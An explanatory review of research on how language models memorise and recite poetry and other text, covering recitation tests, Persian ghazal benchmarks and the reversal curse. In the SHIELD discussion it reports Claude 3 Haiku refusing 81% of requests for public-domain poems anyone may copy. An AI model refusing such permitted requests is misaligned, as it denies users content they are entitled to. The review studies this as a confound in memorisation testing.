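Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times ChatGPT was trained on each poem. Wang and Li (2024), in *Schrodinger's Memory*, avoided this problem by training small open models on each of two sets, 2,000 Chinese poems and 2,000 English poems, for 100 epochs, or complete passes through the data. They then gave each model the author and title, plus the dynasty for Chinese poems, and counted a poem as recalled only if the output matched it exactly.

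Every model tested on the English poems recited more than 99% of them. The Chinese poems were harder. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters recited 69% and 78% of them, and one with 1.5 billion recited 97%. The same three models recited 45%, 57% and 87% of a set of longer Chinese poems.

A model can therefore retrieve a poem from its title and author if training has linked them to the text often enough. Pythia returned none of D'Souza and Mimno's 240 poems, but the results also make it unlikely that it lacked the capacity, since it has 12 billion parameters, 24 times as many as the smaller Qwen models. It had probably seen the poems too rarely or needed a better cue.

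When a Qwen model got a poem wrong, its output still suited the title and kept the poem's basic structure. Although the model had seen the poem at least 100 times, a reader could easily mistake the output for one made up by a model that had never seen it.

We can't turn these numbers into a rule about copies on the web. At this stage, Wang and Li trained their models only on poems, in the same format as the test, and then tested them. A commercial model is trained on a poem among trillions of other tokens and then goes through further training. The poems also came from public datasets, so the models may have been trained on some of them before the experiment.

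A tester can calculate how likely a model is to generate a text without asking it to recite the text. If the model does recite it and gets it wrong, that doesn't settle whether the model remembers it, because the next attempt might be right. Both points count against Wang and Li, who argue that a model's memory of a text is indeterminate until someone asks for it and therefore named this kind of memory after Schrödinger's cat.

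### Asking more than once

D'Souza and Mimno ran all three prompts on ChatGPT twice in one day, and it returned a different set of poems each time. After further repetition, they sorted the poems by whether ChatGPT retrieved them always, frequently, about half the time, rarely or never. Random sampling would explain some of this variation, but Sawicki and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero still left some variation with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

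A single run misses many of the poems in the middle groups. If a model recites a poem on half of its attempts, one run has a 50% chance of missing it, but the chance that five runs all miss it is only 3%. If the model recites the poem on one attempt in ten, that chance is still 59%. The number of poems recited at least once depends on the number of runs, so a study should report both numbers and the success rate for each poem.

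Repeating the test adds little risk of false positives, because a model that has not memorised a poem is very unlikely to match 70% of it by luck, even in a hundred attempts.

### Inventions and refusals

Repeated runs help less when a model fails to quote a poem for the same reason each time. In February 2023, ChatGPT typically failed by inventing a poem. When D'Souza and Mimno asked for Eve Ewing's "what I mean when I say I'm sharpening my oyster knife", it confidently supplied a fake. When they objected, it apologised and produced another, written in the voice of a stereotyped Black woman from Chicago. In July, its typical failure was different, and it replied that it knew of no such poem.

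By then, ChatGPT had also begun to refuse some requests by citing copyright. It refused to give the text of Sylvia Plath's "Daddy" for this reason, but recited it in response to the same request later that day. A moderation filter could also show a warning and delete the prompt if a title contained "damned" or a poem was about suicide.

The 30% rule treats all these replies as failures to recall. An invention does suggest that the model could not retrieve the poem on that attempt, but a copyright refusal shows almost nothing about whether the model has memorised it. Suppose a model recites 30 of 100 poems, invents text for 20 and refuses to recite 50. Reporting that it has memorised 30% would be misleading, because it might also have memorised all 50 of the poems it refused to recite.

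Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) counted refusals separately in *SHIELD*. They prompted models for 100 popular public-domain English poems, giving either the title and author or the first 50 words. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with gaps. The table averages the results from the two prompts.

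| Model | Overlap with the poem | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.72 | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.22 | 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.17 | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.13 | 81% |

Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Haiku have similarly low overlap scores for different reasons. Mistral almost always tried to answer, so it had probably not memorised most of the poems. Claude usually refused, even though anyone may freely copy these poems, so its score is weak evidence of what it had memorised.

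The refusal rates are approximate because Liu and colleagues identified refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases such as "I apologize" and "I cannot provide". Their list also included "I do not have the information", which is an admission of ignorance, and they counted replies blocked by a provider's safety filter. A more useful count would separate copyright refusals, admissions of ignorance, blocked replies and invented poems.

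Invented text should be counted separately because a model that refuses less often does not necessarily recite more. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models for song lyrics in several languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused every English request for a Korean song but only 28% of the same requests in Chinese. Its overlap with the real lyrics rose only from 0.09 to 0.10 because it was mostly inventing them.

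### Newer models and blocked recitation

Newer models can recite at least some famous poetry very accurately. In 2026, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh gave models lines from Shakespeare's sonnets and asked for the next line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 96.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 succeeded 92.6% of the time. This task is easier than reciting a whole poem, because the tester supplies the correct line each time. In the Whitman test, low scores for ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost always came from recitations that began correctly and then went wrong.

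Providers now deliberately restrict some recitation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to respect creators' intellectual property. For example, if a user asks for the lyrics of a song that is not in the public domain, the model should decline to give them in full and offer to analyse the song's themes instead.

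A similar refusal would be unsurprising for "Daddy" but surprising for a poem by Whitman, who died in 1892. A test that mixes old and recent poems could therefore make a model seem to remember old poems better when it only refuses less often to quote them. Testers can avoid this by using only public-domain poems or reporting the two groups separately.

Google can also stop a model partway through an answer. Google Cloud lists a stop code called RECITATION for responses that its system has flagged for "unauthorized citations". These stops also affect text that the user has the right to use. Halas, in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, reported getting the code while translating material from Halas's own website. In another post on Google's developer forum, *finishReason*, a developer described Gemini 3 Flash stopping mid-answer while analysing legal documents that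 users had uploaded, and the users saw only a generic error.

In a recitation test, an answer that stops early may be too short to pass the 30% rule, so it would look like a failure to recall. But if the tester gave only a title and a poet, and so none of the poem's text, a RECITATION stop code suggests that the model had started to reproduce an existing text from memory.

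## Completing a verse and picking it out: Hafez, Saadi and Shakespeare

GhazalBench, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh's test on classical Persian poetry, gives a model the poet's name and the first half of a couplet. The model then either writes the second half or picks it out from three candidates. For Saadi's couplets, GPT-5.2 could write only 2.6% of the second halves but picked out 85.5%.

A model that fails to recite a text may therefore still know a good deal about it. It is harder to establish how much of that knowledge is memory of the wording, because a model can also pick the right candidate by its sense, style or even rhyme.

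### The ghazal and the sample

A ghazal is a short Persian love poem that often includes wine, nature and mysticism. It usually has five to fifteen couplets, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *ḠAZAL i. HISTORY*. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh call each half of a couplet a verse. The two verses of the opening couplet rhyme, and the second verse of every later couplet uses the same rhyme, so the pattern is aa, ba, ca and so on.

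Encyclopaedia Iranica's *ḠAZAL ii. CHARACTERISTICS AND CONVENTIONS* explains that the couplets of a ghazal are often only loosely connected, and that each normally makes a complete statement. Even the earliest manuscripts of Hafez differ in the order of the couplets, so a request for the next couplet would sometimes have no single right answer. Asking a model for the second verse of a couplet avoids that problem and matches the way Iranians often begin a well-known couplet and expect the listener to finish it.

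Saadi died around 1293 and Hafez around 1390, and both are canonical masters of the ghazal. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh took the first 100 ghazals from a printed edition of each poet's work, which orders them alphabetically by the last letter of the rhyme. They dropped any ghazal that shared its metre with no other by the same poet, then drew 50 per poet at random, which gave 438 couplets by Hafez and 498 by Saadi.

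### The two tasks

The completion prompt instructed the model to retrieve the authentic second verse and not to invent one. Each model had one attempt, at temperature zero and without web search.

The completion scores include both exact and partial matches, so an answer counts if its edit distance is at most 20% of the verse's length. The average second verse has about 31 characters and seven or eight words, so an answer can have six wrong characters, enough for a wrong word or two, and still count.

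In the recognition task, one of the two wrong candidates came from the same ghazal as the correct verse. The other came from a different ghazal by the same poet, and Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh chose the verse closest in meaning to the correct one, as measured by a separate language model. All three candidates had the same metre, so a model could not identify the answer by rhythm. Random guessing is correct 33% of the time.

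The table gives the percentage of verses each model got right from the poet's name and the first verse alone. To save money, the researchers ran only three models on Saadi.

| Model | Writes Hafez | Picks out Hafez | Writes Saadi | Picks out Saadi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5 | 92.9 | 2.6 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.6 | 58.9 | 0.4 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.1 | 50.9 | 0.4 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6 | 66.0 | – | – |
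| Llama 4 Scout | 0.7 | 46.3 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2 | 51.6 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 | 49.1 | – | – |

Every model was far better at picking out a verse than at completing it. Gemma 3 27B completed one of 438 Hafez verses but picked out about half of them.

### Picking the right verse without remembering it

In one of the published examples, a model could choose correctly without having memorised the couplet. In English, the first verse is "To dwell upon your tress is not the work of every novice". The correct continuation is "For to go beneath the chain is the way of the daring". The wrong candidates are about a subtlety of love and about salvation through doing little harm. Persian poets conventionally compare locks of hair to chains, and the daring are a natural contrast to novices. Someone who knew the tradition but had never read this ghazal would probably choose the right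 verse.

The rhyme gives another clue, which the control for metre does not remove. In Persian, the correct verse ends in *ayyārist* and the verse about salvation in *kam-āzārist*, which rhyme because both verses come from the same ghazal. The remaining candidate ends in *yādast*, which does not rhyme with them. Another published example has the same pattern, and the form of the ghazal makes it likely in most questions. A model that discards the verse that does not rhyme and guesses between the other two will be right 50% of the time.

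Four of the seven models scored between 46% and 52% on Hafez, which is about what this strategy would produce. When models chose wrongly, they also tended to pick the verse from the same ghazal. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to a sense of theme, vocabulary or style. Choosing by rhyme would cause the same errors, and the published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for the weaker models. Suppose a model can identify a share k of the verses and guesses the rest from m candidates. Its score will be:

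score = k + (1 − k) ÷ m

Gemma 3 27B's score of 51.6% gives a k of 27% if the model guesses among three candidates, but only 3% if it guesses between two. GPT-5.2's score on Saadi gives 78% or 71% under the same two assumptions. GPT-5.2 therefore clearly has some information about verses that it can't write, while Gemma's result may be almost entirely guesswork. Even for GPT-5.2, k includes verses that it identified from their meaning.

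The DeepSeek results are another reason for caution. Both models wrote many more verses of Hafez than of Saadi, yet they picked out Saadi's verses at least as often. If they recognized verses mainly by remembering the wording, they should have picked out Hafez's more often.

#### Taking the right answer away

A direct way to measure choice by inference is to remove the correct answer and see what the model picks. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues did this with 100 common Italian proverbs, writing four false endings for each. Their English illustration is "Actions speak louder than words", with the false endings "prouder than swords", "at higher volume compared to speech", "quieter than words" and "when they do". A fifth option was "None of the other answers".

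Grok 3 wrote 94% of the endings correctly and picked out 95% when the true ending was among the options. When all the endings offered were false, it correctly answered "none" 26% of the time. Most of its errors were choosing a literal synonym, such as the ending about higher volume. It had memorised the wording well enough to write it, but still accepted a different wording with the same meaning.

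Recognizing the right ending was sometimes harder than writing it. Gemma 3 27B wrote 67% of the proverb endings but picked out only 48%, and its score fell to 4% when the true ending was left out. Proverbs are short and very common, which makes their endings easier to write, while the false endings were designed to mislead. The gap between the two tasks depends partly on how hard the wrong candidates are, so a high recognition score means little unless we know what those candidates were.

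Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, ran a similar check on single words, in which models read a definition and picked the matching word from four options. When the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that suited the definition, models chose the replacement 28% to 41% of the time. When the right word was present, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the replacement. Inference therefore explained part of the recognition score, but far from all of it.

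Newly written poems provide a different control. *Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could match the two lines of a classical Chinese couplet, choosing from four options, and identify who wrote a poem. It used historical poems and 1,406 works by living poets who follow the same strict rules. Models did roughly 20% to 50% worse on the new poems, while human experts did about equally well on both. Familiarity with the old poems evidently helps models with such tasks. New ghazals by living Persian poets would show how much it helps in GhazalBench.

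### Adding cues

Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh also repeated both tasks with four kinds of extra information about the couplet, each meant to show whether that kind of cue helps a model find the verse. The table gives completion scores in per cent.

| Model and poet | No added cue | Explanation | Paraphrased explanation | Two words | All words, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Hafez | 44.5 | 51.6 | 44.5 | 33.8 | 23.1 |
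| GPT-5.2, Saadi | 2.6 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Hafez | 3.6 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek R1, Hafez | 9.6 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, Saadi | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Hafez | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

**A prose explanation**, taken from a printed commentary, gives the meaning of the whole couplet in ordinary Persian. It tests whether a model can recover the verse's wording from its meaning. Commentators often reuse the poet's vocabulary, so the explanation may also supply some of the answer.

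**A paraphrased explanation**, written by Gemini 3 Flash, changes the original's vocabulary and sentence structure. Automatic measures showed that the paraphrases stayed close in meaning to the originals but shared little of their wording. GPT-5.2 gained seven points on Hafez from the original explanation and nothing from the paraphrase. On Saadi, it kept about half of its gain with the paraphrase. Shared words therefore account for much of the benefit, and for Hafez perhaps all of it.

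Both kinds of explanation had a much larger effect on recognition. Gemma 3 27B went from 51.6% to 95.2% with the original explanation and 90.0% with the paraphrase, although it still wrote only one verse in 438. With an explanation in the prompt, recognition is a test of reading comprehension. For example, in the explanation of one couplet, the speaker asks the cupbearer to pour wine and end the conversation, and one of the three candidates is "O cupbearer, pour the wine and shorten this conversation", so a reader who had never heard of Hafez could choose correctly.

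**Two salient words** from the second verse served as a cue, imitating what a person might remember after forgetting the rest. Gemini 3 Flash chose the words it rated most memorable. The recognition task omitted this cue because it would have made the answer too easy to spot. The cue raised GPT-5.2's score slightly on Saadi but lowered it by almost 11 points on Hafez. On Shakespeare's sonnets, the same kind of cue lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score from 80.3% to 60.0%.

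**When the prompt gives all the words in shuffled order,** the model only has to put them in the right order. It can do this without remembering the verse, since grammar and metre also limit the possible orders. That may be why DeepSeek R1's score on Saadi rose from 0.4% to 8.4%. In the recognition version, the model chose between the real verse and a shuffled copy, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% on Hafez and Gemma 3 12B scored 65.3%, but a model could prefer the real verse because it reads better.

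Most surprisingly, GPT-5.2's score on Hafez fell from 44.5% (195 couplets) with no added cue to 23.1% (101 couplets) with every word of the answer in the prompt. GPT-5.2 therefore completed at least 94 couplets from the first verse alone that it got wrong when it also had all the words of the second. This is probably because the instruction to rearrange the supplied words and the two solved examples changed the task. GPT-5.2 may have treated the verse as a puzzle instead of reciting it.

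### Verses the model knows but doesn't write

The 94 couplets, and some of the wrong answers, show that a failed completion does not mean the model lacks the wording. For one couplet, DeepSeek R1 supplied a half-line about being free of every attachment, which is a real verse by Hafez but from a different ghazal. The scoring rule correctly counted this as a failure, but the failure was in linking the couplet's two verses and is weak evidence about whether R1 had memorised either of them.

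Other wrong answers included invented verses, incomplete ones and prose versions of the meaning. In the published examples, the prompt already contained an explanation of the couplet, so a model that gave a prose version could have taken the meaning from there rather than remembering the content without the wording.

Xia and colleagues tested more directly whether a cue can help a model produce a word it repeatedly fails to produce. They gave six openly available models the definition of a word and asked each to name the word 21 times. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

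The effect was large overall, though that case was unusually clear. The researchers took words that a model had missed in all 21 attempts and sampled 20 more answers for each. In these new attempts, the models named 11.2% of the English words without a cue, 61.6% with the correct first letter, and 4.8% with a wrong letter. For Chinese words, the correct first character raised the figure from 4.5% to 34.3%.

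These models clearly had some knowledge of many words that they had failed to name 21 times. Xia and colleagues can't say whether the letter helped the models retrieve the word or only narrowed a search through words that fit the definition. The result may not apply to verse, because the cue recovered only 2% when the researchers ran the same test on 300 facts that were not about vocabulary.

The design is still useful for poetry. Xia and colleagues added the cue only after a model had failed, so they could directly count the words it then got right. GhazalBench scores all the couplets together, so a cue that helped a model with 50 couplets and made it fail on 50 others would appear to have no effect. GPT-5.2 scores 47 couplets lower on Hafez with the two-word cue than without it, but the cue may also have helped it with some couplets it had missed. Listing the couplets gained and lost separately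 would show whether it did.

### Memory for content and memory for wording

A model can also store the content of a text without being able to state it on request. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the answer, and whether it could recall the fact by asking direct questions, worded in different ways, without the passage.

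By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third unless they could reason before answering. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A model may therefore need a cue that resembles the original text, especially for material it saw less often.

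These scores measure knowledge of content, because any wording of the right answer counted. GhazalBench's completion task can miss that knowledge, because it gives no credit for an accurate paraphrase of a verse by Saadi.

Translation can separate the two kinds of memory. OWL, a 2025 test of recall for novels, covers several languages and includes translations that the models can't have seen. A model that names the novel from a passage in such a translation must be using the content, such as the characters, places and events, because it has no stored copy of the wording to match. A similar test for Hafez would present new translations of couplets from the ghazals and ask the model to identify the originals. Names would help much less than they do with novels, because so many ghazals share the same images of wine, gardens and the beloved.

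### Base models against post-trained models

Most of the models in GhazalBench had been post-trained, which may make a model worse at continuing a text. To check this, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh compared two base models with their post-trained versions on Shakespeare's sonnets. Each model received one line and had to supply the next.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 2.0% |
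| Gemma 2 9B | 20.6% | 4.6% |

In each pair, the base model completed more than four times as many lines as the other model. The Gemma 2 base model also beat the newer and much larger post-trained Gemma 3 27B, which completed 6.0%. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two generations differ in more than post-training.

Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh call the result preliminary because they had only two pairs of models and prompted the base and post-trained models differently. The post-trained models received a page of instructions, while the base models received just Shakespeare's name and the line. The shorter prompt looks much more like the sonnet as it appears in training data, so the prompt alone might explain some of the gap. Giving the post-trained models the shorter prompt as well would show how much.

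Another experiment supports the idea that post-training changes how a model responds to a cue more than what it has stored. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3, a post-trained version. They gave each model 200 tokens from a book and counted how often it largely reproduced the next 50. The rate fell from 16.0% in the base model to 1.2% in Tulu 3. They also asked each model for public-domain books and poems by title and author, and counted how often it got most of the opening right. This rate hardly changed, from 26.5% to 28.0%.

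Post-training seems to have taught the model to recite when asked and otherwise to write something of its own. If it had erased the texts, both rates should have fallen. The two tests used different works, so this evidence is not conclusive.

The same researchers then trained a version of Tulu to obey a switch in its system prompt. It quoted 27.5% of the works with "Copying: Yes" and only 10.5% with "Copying: No". The weights were the same in both conditions, so a tester who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the model had memorised by more than half.

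### Differences between poets and languages

A model that scores low on Persian verse can still recite English verse well. In Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh's Shakespeare test, which used 350 pairs of consecutive lines from 50 sonnets, DeepSeek R1 completed 91.7% of the second lines, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did even better. Claude had scored only 3.6% on Hafez. A test in Persian alone would have ranked Claude close to Llama 4 Scout, which completed 19.7% of the Shakespeare lines.

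The obvious explanation for the gap is that English poetry is probably much more common in the training data, but the languages and the poems also differ in other ways. Refusals are unlikely to explain the gap, since all three poets died centuries ago.

The contrast between Hafez and Saadi is more informative because it holds the language and the poetic form constant. GPT-5.2 completed 195 of 438 couplets by Hafez but only 13 of 498 by Saadi. Chance differences in which poems were chosen can't explain this gap of 42 percentage points. Even if GPT-5.2 could complete either every couplet of a ghazal or none, the standard error for Hafez would be about seven points. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh also reran the Saadi test on all 100 ghazals they had collected, and the scores barely changed.

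The amount of Persian in a model's training data therefore can't fully explain how well it recites a particular Persian poet. The number of copies of each poem may matter more. Iranians use Hafez's poems for divination, and scholars have written several commentaries on them, so his couplets may appear in more places online than Saadi's. But Saadi is well known too, and Encyclopaedia Iranica notes that many lines from his ghazals have become proverbs.

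Researchers could search an open collection of Persian web text for each couplet, as Walsh and colleagues searched Dolma for English poems. If the 13 Saadi lines that GPT-5.2 got right were proverbial, and the Hafez lines it got wrong were rarely quoted, exposure would convincingly explain the results for both poets.

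## Asking for the line before

A language model that can continue a text from almost any point often can't supply the line before that point. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8%.

The last line of a poem is therefore a poor cue for recitation. A model may fail to give the line before it and still be able to recite the whole poem from the beginning. Naming the poem or its form from the last line is much easier.

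### Turning a forward prediction around

Training teaches a left-to-right model to predict each line from the lines before it. For the closing couplet of Sonnet 18, the model learns the probability of the last line, B, given the line before it, A. A tester who asks for the line before needs the opposite, the probability of A given B. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ÷ Σ P(A′) × P(B | A′)

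P(A) is the probability of line A without any cue. The sum runs over every line A′ that could come before B.

Suppose there are only three candidates, with these invented probabilities:

| Candidate for the line before | P(A) | P(B given A) | Product | P(A given B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So long as men can breathe or eyes can see" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 | 93% |
| "When in eternal lines to time thou grow'st" | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 5% |
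| "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 2% |

The products add up to 0.0323, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Without a cue, the famous opening line is the most likely answer, at 80%. Given the last line, the correct answer has a probability of 93%.

The forward probabilities determine which preceding line is most likely, but finding it takes a search. With three candidate lines, a tester can run the model on each and compare the results. In a production test, the model must produce the line without being given candidates, and ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ different lines.

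When a user asks for the line before, a model predicts the answer directly as a continuation of the question, without running this search. If few training texts give the last line followed by the line before it, the model has had little training on that prediction.

### Novels, idioms and poems

For the Austen test, Allen-Zhu and Li used 2,873 pairs of consecutive sentences from the novel. Each sentence had 50 to 300 characters, which excluded short ones such as "What is his name?" The prompt named the book and asked for the sentence before or after the one given. GPT-4 gave the preceding sentence correctly for about 23 pairs, or 0.8%. It had clearly memorised much of the novel and did not usually refuse to quote it, so neither gaps in memorisation nor refusals explain the drop.

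Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Chinese idioms and poems. They took 2,244 common four-character idioms, hid one character and asked the models to fill it in. In the backward version, the models had to supply the first character from the other three. They estimated that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would get more than 80% of these right. For the poems, they hid either the first or the second line of 233 well-known pairs. The models performed poorly on the backward tasks.

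The idioms show that the size of the search is only part of the problem. Chinese has just a few thousand characters in common use, so a program could try each one in the gap and check which makes the other three most likely. A model that can complete an idiom forwards could supply these likelihoods, but it doesn't compare them when it answers in one step.

Allen-Zhu and Li tried Shakespeare's sonnets too, but dropped them because ChatGPT was poor at supplying even the next line. Sonnets would be a fair test for newer models, since the best of them rarely missed the next line in Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment.

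### Invented people and the reversal curse

GPT-4's failures might only reflect gaps in its training data. To rule this out, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six facts: birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city.

They then trained the models to name people from their facts, using half of the people, and tested them on the other half. The training data therefore contained every fact the models needed and many examples of the task. Their accuracy was still close to zero, even when they were given all six facts and had to produce only a first name. When given a name and asked for a fact, a model trained on five varied biographies of each person answered more than 96% of questions correctly.

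Accuracy improved only when the training biographies gave some facts before the first mention of the name. Repeating the full name at the start of every sentence didn't help, even though the later mentions followed facts from earlier sentences. This is probably because the model could copy the name from earlier in the biography and didn't have to work it out from the facts.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same failure and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each fact. When the description came first in both the training text and the question, the model named the person 96.7% of the time. It almost never gave the name from the description if the training text had put the name first.

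Given the description, GPT-3 also assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same training set, so sampling more answers would not have helped. To detect such a memory, a tester has to measure it in the direction the model learned it.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. Models can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so pasting in a poem and asking for an earlier line would test whether the model can read the poem rather than whether it remembers it.

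*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", so a fair test of reversal must use a proper inverse relation. Asking for the line before meets this condition, because one line comes before another exactly when the other comes after it.

Later experiments suggest that the order of the training text is the main cause. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and backward accuracy nearly identical. The same experiments ruled out a failure to understand inverse relations as the explanation.

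Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because so many facts are rare. They propose training on each text twice, once as written and once reversed, while keeping units such as names intact. Extra copies of a poem mostly train a model to recite it forwards, because almost every copy has the lines in the same order.

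### Reciting forwards to find an earlier line

In an apparent exception, GPT-4 could often give the Bible verse before a given one. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it wrote down the given verse's number, such as 9:5, subtracted one to get 9:4, and recited that verse. Some online copies of the Bible put the number before the verse and others put it after, so the model could go from verse to number and from number to verse without reversing the order of its training text.

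A model could use a similar method on Sonnet 18, identifying the poem from its last line, reciting it from the beginning and stopping at the second-to-last line. Models that reason before answering can do this in their reasoning.

Reasoning does shrink the gap for facts. Calderon and colleagues asked two questions about each of their Wikipedia facts, a direct question whose answer came later in the source passage and a reverse question whose answer came first. For example, if a passage mentions Oasis and then the club where the band played its first gig, the answer to the direct question is the club and the answer to the reverse question is Oasis.

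Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled the answers to 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones about facts it had stored. Reasoning added about 12 points for direct questions and 19 for reverse ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two. Without reasoning, all 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. The Bayes example suggests another explanation. When the prompt lists the candidates, a model doesn't have to search for them and may be able to check each one using what it learned in the forward direction.

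The result also seems to conflict with Berglund and colleagues' experiment on invented facts, in which the model's probabilities showed no sign of the reversed association. This may be because the invented facts appeared in the training data in only one order, whereas many facts on Wikipedia probably appear elsewhere in the opposite order. Lines of verse are more like the invented facts, so a small gap on Wikipedia facts doesn't guarantee a small gap on poems.

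### A model that doesn't write strictly left to right

If the order of prediction causes the problem, a model that learns to predict in every direction should have less of it. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a model, LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters. During training they hid a random share of the tokens in each text, and the model predicted the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps.

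They tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, asking for either the next line or the previous one. The first version of the paper gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 | 6.4 |

One published example resembles the toy calculation with Sonnet 18. The cue was Wang Wei's line about hearing voices, and the correct answer was the line before it, about an empty mountain. LLaDA gave that line. GPT-4o gave a famous line about falling flowers from a different poem and attributed both lines to Li Qingzhao.

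The scores support the claim that LLaDA is much less sensitive to direction, but they are weaker evidence that it is better at recalling previous lines. With 496 pairs, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about three points, so LLaDA's lead of 4.4 points over Qwen could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 8.1 points over GPT-4o is more convincing.

The comparison also can't show how much of LLaDA's balance comes from its training method, because Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens and LLaDA on 2.3 trillion, and the mix of texts differed too. Nie and colleagues had trained a left-to-right model of similar size on LLaDA's data for other comparisons. Running that model on the same poems would have been a much better test.

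Other work also suggests that the training method matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. But *DiffER* (2026) describes a diffusion model that correctly answered 92% of forward questions such as "Who is A's parent?" and still did far worse in reverse. Training a model with text on both sides of a gap evidently isn't always enough to make it recall facts in reverse.

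*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its models were trained on statements with some words hidden, as LLaDA was. One group of models learned to answer reversed questions only if training sometimes hid the first item in the statement and made them predict it from the rest. Even then, the forward and reverse versions of a fact had very different internal representations. These models seem to have learned each direction separately rather than storing a single fact they could use in both directions.

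GPT-4o's 34.3% is also far above GPT-4's 0.8% on *Pride and Prejudice*. The models and texts differ, but a likely reason is that people sometimes quote or discuss famous couplets starting with the second line, while hardly anyone quotes two ordinary sentences of a novel in reverse order.

### The position of the cue

A last line also differs from a first line in position in the text. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* that position matters a great deal even when a model only has to continue forwards.

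They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of them from Project Gutenberg books. The books included groups of 500 passages of 8,192 tokens each, which appeared in the training data between one and 128 times. The test cue was 50 to 5,000 tokens long and began either at the start of a passage or up to 2,048 tokens into it.

Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of the 500 passages that appeared 128 times in its training data. Recall fell sharply when the cue began further into the passage, and a longer cue made up for only part of the loss.

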